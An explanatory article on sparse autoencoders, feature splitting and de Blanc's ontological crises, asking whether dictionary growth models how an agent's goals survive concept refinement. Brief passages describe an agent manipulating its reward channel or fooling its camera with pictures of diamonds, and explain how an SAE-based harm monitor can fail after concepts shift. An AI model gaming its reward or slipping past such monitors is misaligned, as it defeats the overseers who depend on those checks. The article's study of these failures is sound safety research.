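# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as a model of how concepts are refined

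## What does a sparse autoencoder do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained network produce its output. Most of this work studies language models, the networks behind chatbots. Many dictionary entries match something a person can name, such as text in French. Researchers also look for entries that track deception, toxicity or harm.

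The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries often replace a single broad one. This is called feature splitting. It resembles a problem that may arise when an agent learns to divide the world into finer kinds of thing while its goals still refer to the old, coarser kinds. Whether feature splitting can serve as a small, measurable model of that problem depends on what a dictionary entry is and how it forms.

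### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. A list of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space.

Many neurons in language models respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

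A concept can still have a direction of its own, that is, a fixed pattern across many neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, in a form equivalent to

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A feature is a property that the network represents. On a typical input, most of the $f_i$ are zero.

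A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A reading along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference causes little error when features rarely occur together.

Shi and colleagues show why with an example that stores two features in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and store them as $x = f_1 - f_2$. The function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers both features: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gives $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives $f_2$. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature occurs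 on one input in a hundred, the failure occurs on one in ten thousand. A linear function of $x$ recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Three features fit into a plane in a similar way. With directions 120° apart, each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When only feature 1 is present, at strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and ReLU removes the two false readings by setting negative values to zero. When all three features are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from an input with no features.

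The directions are known from the start in these toy cases, but in a trained network nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. An SAE estimates both from the activations alone.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than the dimension of $x$. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

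$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent. Its activation, $z_i$, is how strongly it fires on this input. Its decoder direction, $d_i$, is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The decoder therefore computes $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, which has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers hope that the $d_i$ match the network's own $w_i$, but the equations don't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues therefore use "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for what the network represents.

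Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because a stronger, iterative algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. One linear map followed by a ReLU is close to what a layer of the network can compute.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation vectors at one layer (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion), and adjust the SAE's weights to lower the average of a loss:

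$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\Big], \qquad \|d_i\|_2 = 1$$

The language model stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) makes explicit. Only the SAE learns.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the L1 norm of $z$, which here is the sum of the latents' activations because ReLU leaves none of them negative. Penalizing this sum usually keeps most latents at zero. The number of latents above zero on an input is L0, which researchers usually report as an average over tokens. L0 changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training cannot lower it directly, and L1 serves as a substitute.

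The length of $d_i$ is constrained because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser (Dorrell, 2026, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*).

L1 also penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so even the right latents fire too weakly. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this as a shrinkage bias. Several later designs avoid it. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and penalises L0 through an approximate gradient.

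### A small example

In a small example, a network has three neurons, and its SAE has five latents and no decoder bias. The activation is $x = (1.3,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$. Latent 3 fires on questions and latent 4 on French text, so the input might be a question in French.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
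| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.06 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−2, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.84 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $1.0 \cdot (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 \cdot (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and their activations sum to an L1 of 3.0. The reconstruction differs from the input by 0.1 in the first coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on this input is $0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31$.

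Latents 1, 2 and 3 could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with activations of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0. But L1 would then be 3.9 and the loss 0.39, so the two-latent description has the lower loss despite its error. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the exact description would have the lower loss, 0.0039 against 0.013. The example also shows shrinkage. With $\lambda$ back at 0.1, lowering latent 3 from 1.0 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the loss falls.

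### The size of the dictionary

The researcher chooses the number of latents $m$, also called the dictionary's width, before training, so it does not measure how many features the network has. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Later teams trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of the Claude latents ever became active. "Gemma Scope", the paper that introduced an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

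Two dictionaries of different sizes can thus describe the same frozen network. If a latent splits in the larger one, or if a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover (feature absorption), only the description has changed. Dorrell adds that any odd pattern in an SAE may come from the method's assumptions as much as from the network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features in any deep sense or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

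An SAE can explain much of the variance in a network's activations without recovering the directions that produced them. Shi and colleagues report a test in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two widely used designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a counterpart in the dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the outcome depends heavily on the design. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has recovered them.

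### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent has a direction and a record of when it fires, but no label. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers give the top-activating texts to a language model, which writes a short description. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent fires on other text. Some descriptions instead cover the latent's effect on the output, such as which words become more likely when it is active.

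*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats every such description as a hypothesis. The survey considers the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected examples, moderate if the label predicts firing on new positive and negative cases, and stronger if the label survives near misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. This caution is reasonable because top-activating texts don't show when a latent fires weakly, or when it should fire but doesn't. For example, a latent labeled "deception" might track stories about fraud.

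People also find patterns readily. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Automated interpretability scores have a similar weakness. SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

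### Probes, ablation and steering

Three further tools test a latent or a direction from other sides.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear map, that researchers train on labelled examples to read a chosen property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes for castling rights scored 0.89 even on a chess model with random weights, because castling rights go together with the move number and the notation. On a measure of how many board properties a method can classify, linear probes on a trained chess model scored 0.98, while the best SAEs scored 0.48. Much of the board information was therefore in the activations but had no latent that matched it well.

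Ablation means setting a latent's activation to zero and watching what happens to the output. The details matter. If one ablates latent 4 in the example above and feeds the network the new reconstruction, the network receives (0, 0, 1.0), and the 0.1 that the SAE never captured has gone as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by changing only the latent's own contribution:

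$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ is the edited list of activations. This gives (0.1, 0, 1.0). A change in the output is then evidence that the contribution of latent 4 matters for the behaviour. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, since a second pathway may carry the same information.

Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction, or holds a latent at a fixed value, to test whether that is enough to change the output as the label predicts. It can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues built a direction from two components, one that correlated with a concept but had no connection to the output, and one that was normally inactive but could change the output. Patching along this direction changed the model's answers through a pathway the unedited model had not used. Strong steering can also impair other abilities. When Wu and colleagues compared several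 methods, larger steering factors reduced instruction following for all of them.

### SAEs in 2026

SAEs are widely used, but opinion about them is divided. For a concept that researchers can name in advance, the evidence favours simpler methods. Shi and colleagues find that supervised directions outperform SAE latents on the benchmarks they review, and Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe for prediction and trying direct activation directions for control. They see an SAE's advantage as its reusable vocabulary, which can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for and can be used for many questions at once. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses latents to select data for fine-tuning language models. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about the method itself. They tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072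 latents on two embedding models and argue that larger dictionaries recover progressively more of a shared set of basic features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata challenges the premise behind SAEs. His working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons and that researchers can study neurons directly, without an SAE. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still have no guarantee of a complete picture.

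## What happens to a goal when the concept it refers to is refined?

A planning agent needs a model of the world and a goal, and the goal usually refers to something in the model. If the agent later adopts a better model, what the goal refers to may appear there only in finer pieces, or may be missing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or kinds of thing an agent uses to model the world.

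His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the goal has a clear meaning. In a quantum model atoms are not basic objects, and the model may not include them. The agent then has no way to score the model's states against its goal.

A goal stated in terms of sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because a designer cares about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. The article *ontology identification* gives a similar example, in which an agent that wants camera images of diamonds could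 put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

### Translating the goal

Let $O_0$ be the old ontology, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ a utility function, which gives each state of $O_0$ a number for how good it is. $U$ gives no numbers to the states of $O_1$. De Blanc therefore looks for a translation map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and scores each new state by its translation. He writes the resulting utility function as $U \circ \phi$. The map may be uncertain. It then gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new state $s$ receives the average of their utilities:

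$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{o \in O_0} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

Choosing $\phi$ is the hard part. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should be nearly a one-to-one match. He also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ even though it need not be an exact inverse.

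The two maps are good if they let each model simulate the other. De Blanc uses models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. To predict what an action does in the new ontology, the agent can translate its state into the old ontology with $\phi$, apply the old model $T_0^x$, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The result, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$, should be close to the new model's prediction, $T_1^x$. The same test applies in the other direction. For the sensors, $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

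De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when $Q$ gives no probability to something that can happen under $P$. Each column of the matrices is a distribution, so he adds up the divergences of the columns and looks for the two maps that minimise the total:

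$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation matrix in both sensor terms, so the matrix dimensions are incompatible, but his prose describes the comparison correctly.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

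He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, that is, by making small changes that lower the total. The search found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Value under $U \circ \phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

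The right end keeps its value of 1, and the agent still goes there.

The sensors help to match the ends, because each end has its own reading in both models. The three inner locations give the same reading, so only the effect of movement distinguishes them. Suppose $\phi$ assigned the middle location entirely to old location 2. A step left from old location 2 leads to the left end, but a step left from the middle location leads to new location 2. If the left end translates back only to the left end, the prediction gives zero probability to what happens, and the divergence is infinite. Dividing the middle location between two old ones avoids this.

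The translation is still poor at the middle location. When the agent steps right from there, the old model assigns probability 0.503 to old location 3 and 0.496 to the right end. Old location 3 translates back to new location 4 with probability 0.715, so the translated prediction gives new location 4 a probability of $0.503 \times 0.715 \approx 0.36$, although the agent is certain to arrive there. The divergence for this step is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$.

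The goal carries over because it refers to a part of the old ontology that the change left intact. If the goal had been to stand at old location 3, $U \circ \phi$ would be $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$. The agent would prefer new location 4 and value the middle location about half as much.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models with fixed sensors and actions, and the computation is not feasible for large ontologies. An agent may also have less need to search for a map between ontologies than he assumes, since the evidence for a new ontology often suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities.

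### Does the translated goal become a staircase?

Critics of the method have objected that $U \circ \phi$ can have unintended jumps in value. Suppose an agent believes that the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to get as far along it as possible, so $U(x) = x$. It then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If $\phi$ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 40 to 49 all have a value of 4 and position 50 has a value of 5. The agent then gains nothing by moving from 41 to 49, but gains a whole unit by moving from 49 to 50.

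Values can change gradually because $\phi$ can give probabilities. In the corridor example, a graded goal with $U = (0, 1, 2, 3)$ gives the five new locations values of 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The middle location's value falls between those of its neighbours, whereas an all-or-nothing map would have given it the same value as one of them.

This only helps where the best $\phi$ is uncertain. The criterion for choosing $\phi$ depends on predictions and not on how smooth the goal is. The old goal doesn't determine the choice either, because on the line with 100 positions, the staircase and the straight line $(x - 4.5)/10$ have the same average over every block of ten. To choose between them, the agent needs a further preference that was not part of $U$, such as one for smooth utility functions.

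### When does an exact map exist?

De Blanc's criterion can select a map even when every available map is poor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an exact map must exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. The "latents" of the title are these hidden variables, not the units of an SAE.

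Suppose a doctor's report and a police report describe the same event. A hidden variable mediates between the reports if, once its value is known, neither report gives any further information about the other. A variable is redundant if a reader can work out its value from either report alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediating variable always determines a redundant one, because the mediator accounts for everything the reports share. If a reader can tell from either report whether there was harm, then "harm" is a function of any finer variable that mediates between the reports, such as the kind of injury. The finer concept can then be translated exactly back into the old one.

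A variable that is both mediating and redundant is a natural latent. Temperature is an example for a gas in equilibrium, because separate chunks of the gas have the same temperature and, once it is known, the details of one chunk give no information about those of another. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in their setting, an agent can guarantee that its concept is a function of another agent's concept only if its own is a natural latent. The concept has to be recoverable from each observation separately because the other agent might use a single observation as its hidden variable.

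The theorems also hold approximately when their conditions do. But they help little if the doctor and the police often disagree about whether there was harm, and a rule about harm is hardest to apply in the cases where the two disagree.

### Four kinds of change

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is several problems of different difficulty. He separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context, such as a gesture that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. When a rule has to apply to finer concepts, it helps to distinguish between a clean split, an added concept, a redrawn boundary and a wholesale replacement. An example of such a rule is one against harm that gives harmful actions a utility of −1 and harmless ones 0.

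In a clean split, every harmful action falls into exactly one finer kind, say physical or financial harm, and no harmless action falls into either. If the old reward for harm was −1, both kinds also receive −1. Stuart Armstrong's *technical model refinement formalism* describes this with a map $q$ from new situations to old ones, which here sends both kinds to "harm". He calls a reward function $R^*$ on the new situations a refactoring of the old function $R$ if $R^*(e) = R(q(e))$ for every new situation $e$. After a clean split, $q$ is defined for every new situation, so there is exactly one refactoring.

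An agent's behaviour may change even when its goal is translated into the refined concepts without altering what it penalises. The translated rule gives a small theft and a killing the same penalty, although the agent can now tell them apart. The agent's probabilities may also shift. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew considers someone who thinks a friend is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and who then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew argues that it can be reasonable to spread belief equally over the four categories, which raises the probability of "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose an agent did the same with harmful, neutral and beneficial actions after "harmful" split in two. If every harmful action carried a penalty of 1, its expected penalty would rise from 0.33 to 0.5.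 It would become more cautious, although its goal and its evidence about how common harm is had not changed.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating such cases in two stages, first explaining how the set of possibilities changes and then giving a rule for extending beliefs to the new set. De Blanc's procedure follows a similar order, finding the map before translating the goal.

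An added concept covers cases that the old ontology did not. Pettigrew calls this an expansion, as when someone adds "leftist" to a list that had only liberals, centrists and conservatives. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an AI system whose designers told it to respect user autonomy before anyone had thought about synthetic relationships being used to manipulate consent. A rule against harm written then would not cover this either. In the *technical model refinement formalism*, $q$ may cover only some of the new situations, and the old reward function assigns no value to the rest. De Blanc's method would still return a number, because it must translate every new state to some distribution over old ones. But it would choose old states that make similar predictions, and a harmful action can have observable effects similar to those of harmless ones.

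A redrawn boundary puts some old harmful cases and some old harmless ones into the same new category. Suppose the agent forms the concept "pain that the person agreed to", and 60% of the cases in it used to count as harm. If $\phi$ reflects these proportions, every case receives −0.6, which is the wrong value for all of them under the old rule. Armstrong says that a refinement "splinters" a reward function if there is no unique natural way to extend it. In one of his examples, happiness and smiling stop occurring together, and a reward that tracked both could continue as a reward for either.

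Choosing the refined concept's boundary can be a moral decision. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible and knows only about atoms. After it learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The article compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, which people cannot answer just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

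Some cases may also not need an answer. In the discussion *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asked how any method could guarantee safety if there was no true boundary to find. Another replied that the true function need not cover everything. A method could leave odd cases unresolved, such as a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and reassembles. An agent following a rule about harm would then recognise some actions as undecided and either refrain from them or ask. That is safer than an average, but works only if the agent can tell which cases are undecided.

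If an agent's model is replaced wholesale, the new one may have no counterpart of "harm". *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment and then looks in it for the variable that its goal describes. For a goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent must find both John Smith and his health in the model, and it may fail. *Ontology identification* suggests that an agent that cannot give up its old ontology, and can only conceive of worlds made of classical atoms, will explain quantum experiments by a huge computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. If its goal is to make diamonds, it will then try to make them in the world outside that computer.

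Only the clean split is strictly a refinement, meaning that the finer categories together cover the same cases as the old one. It is also the easiest case to translate. Such changes can happen without new physics, since an agent may well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what atoms are made of.

### The agent and the overseer

So far, the changing vocabulary has been the agent's, but an overseer may also state rules in terms of the agent's internal features. For example, it might use an SAE to monitor a language model and block every answer on which a "harm" latent fires above 2.0. This rule depends on the overseer's dictionary, which the model's own goals, if it has any, don't refer to.

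If the overseer trains a larger dictionary on the same frozen network, only the description of the network changes, and the overseer has to work out which new latents together replace the old one. A mistake here blocks harmless answers or lets harmful ones through. Growing a dictionary may therefore be a model of the overseer's problem, but it models the agent's only by analogy.

If further training gives the network finer concepts, the agent may pursue something different, and the overseer's old latent may no longer match what the network represents. *Ontology identification* notes that programmers who locate a concept by inspecting an agent's model might need to inspect it again after each ontological shift. Having the agent ask the programmers could also fail, because its definition of a programmer may fail in the same shift as its definition of a diamond.

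A rule can also fail when nobody's concepts have changed. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to sort them by colour and then mistake a white cat for a dog. More varied pictures can correct this. *The Specification Trap* argues that new data does not help in the same way when the categories change meaning, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. For example, if raters can only mark answers as harmful or harmless, their marks don't record which kinds of harm are worse. The argument is weaker if an overseer notices the change, since raters can learn new categories.

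### What a laboratory model must supply

To study the problem in a laboratory, researchers need a system in which they can inspect both vocabularies. Otherwise they cannot distinguish a clean split from a redrawn boundary, because in both cases it can look as if several narrow concepts have replaced one broad concept.

They also need a map between the two vocabularies. Labels are not enough, because two latents labeled "harm" may fire on different texts. This is why de Blanc wanted the map to depend on structure alone. The map should also show which new concepts have no counterpart in the old vocabulary, since a method that must translate every concept will hide them.

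Researchers have to be able to measure the concept's behavioural role before and after the change. That role consists of when the concept is active and how behaviour changes when researchers turn it up or off. A map can look correct even though behaviour has changed, as with the agent that became more cautious after a clean split. In the corridor, the test would be whether the agent still walks to the right end.

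Finally, the refinement needs a cause relevantly similar to the one in de Blanc's problem, where the agent adopts a new ontology because it believes that the new one describes its environment more accurately. In a laboratory, concepts might split for another reason, such as a researcher giving a dictionary more entries. The finer concepts might then divide the old one along lines that no agent would use to predict the world, and a goal that survived this split might not survive the change of ontology that de Blanc describes.

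## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer language model. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

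Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict much the same next tokens, but the digit latent predicts another digit much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent had no obvious pattern until they noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that encode readable text. When they decoded the strings that most strongly activate each latent, only the third latent's strings contained such text.

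Together the three latents seem to cover the same cases as the old one, as a refinement requires. But their labels don't divide those cases by a single principle. For example, "ICAgICAg" consists of letters and also encodes text, so it fits two of the three labels.

Another example is a latent in the 512-latent dictionary that fires mainly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The finer latents differ both in when they fire and in which words they make more likely. A still larger dictionary has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to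 "the" in particular contexts.

A coarse latent in a small dictionary may not match any feature of the network. Some of these latents fire on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" at the start of "Pattern". The network could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, so it would gain little by using neurons for this. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output. They believe that the network has only these specific features, and that the small dictionary was too small to separate them.

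Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Dorrell, however, argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. Latents at one dictionary size were observed to both split and merge to form the latents at the next, a more complicated pattern than a tree.

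### New concepts on Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a similar comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, which splits into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary can also add concepts. The two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found no related latent in the smallest.

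Whether a concept gets its own latent depends strongly on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents, so this frequency was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion such latents to have the same chance.

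A concept without a latent may still be present in the network. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may also capture a concept through a combination of latents. They note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Adding a New York City latent would then give a separate latent to a concept the old dictionary could already express.

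### How researchers measure a split

To show that one latent has split into others, researchers need to know which latents are related. One way is to compare their decoder directions using cosine similarity. If two latents have a similarity close to 1, they add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction.

Decoder directions don't show when a latent fires, so Bricken and colleagues compared activations. They took the tokens on which one latent fires and computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on those tokens. They then did the same for the tokens on which the other latent fires, and kept the larger value:

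$$s(i,j) = \max\big(\cos(z_i, z_j \mid z_i > 0),\ \cos(z_i, z_j \mid z_j > 0)\big)$$

Suppose a general latent fires at strength 1 on 10,000 tokens, and a specific latent fires at strength 1 on 100 of them. Their cosine similarity is $100/(100 \times 10) = 0.1$ over the 10,000 tokens, but 1 over the 100 tokens where both fire. Keeping the larger value links the specific latent to the general one even though it fires much less often. Bricken and colleagues drew a link when $s$ exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read.

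In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting using a labelled concept and only one dictionary. They trained k-sparse probes, classifiers that may use only $k$ latents, to predict a word's first letter. If adding a second latent sharply improves the classifier's F1 score, the concept is probably split between the two latents. The F1 score combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

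Their example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Neither latent classifies the letter well alone, but together they do much better. For the letter "N", a second latent makes little difference. If one latent fired on 85% of the "L" tokens and on nothing else, its F1 score would be $2 \times 0.85/1.85 \approx 0.92$, and a second latent that fired on exactly the rest would raise the score to 1. Chanin and colleagues count a split when a second latent raises the score by more than 0.03. In the clear cases they inspected, the score rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

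This method can only find splits in concepts for which researchers have labels. Its advantage is that it tests whether the finer latents together recover the old concept, which similar directions do not guarantee. Feature absorption can still leave the recovery incomplete.

None of these measures shows that the new latents have different roles in the network. Shi and colleagues looked for a causal test of this for a split reported in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found none. The different predictions of the "the" latents suggest that those latents have different roles, but this evidence comes from a single-layer network.

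### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied dictionary size more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues' "true features" would be such a set. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty. The table below shows the trend across five of them, and its third column is L0 divided by the number of latents.

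| Latents | Active per token (L0) | Share of latents active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only slightly more of them are active on each token, so the average latent fires about a hundred times less often. This could happen because old latents split or because the larger dictionary adds latents for rare concepts.

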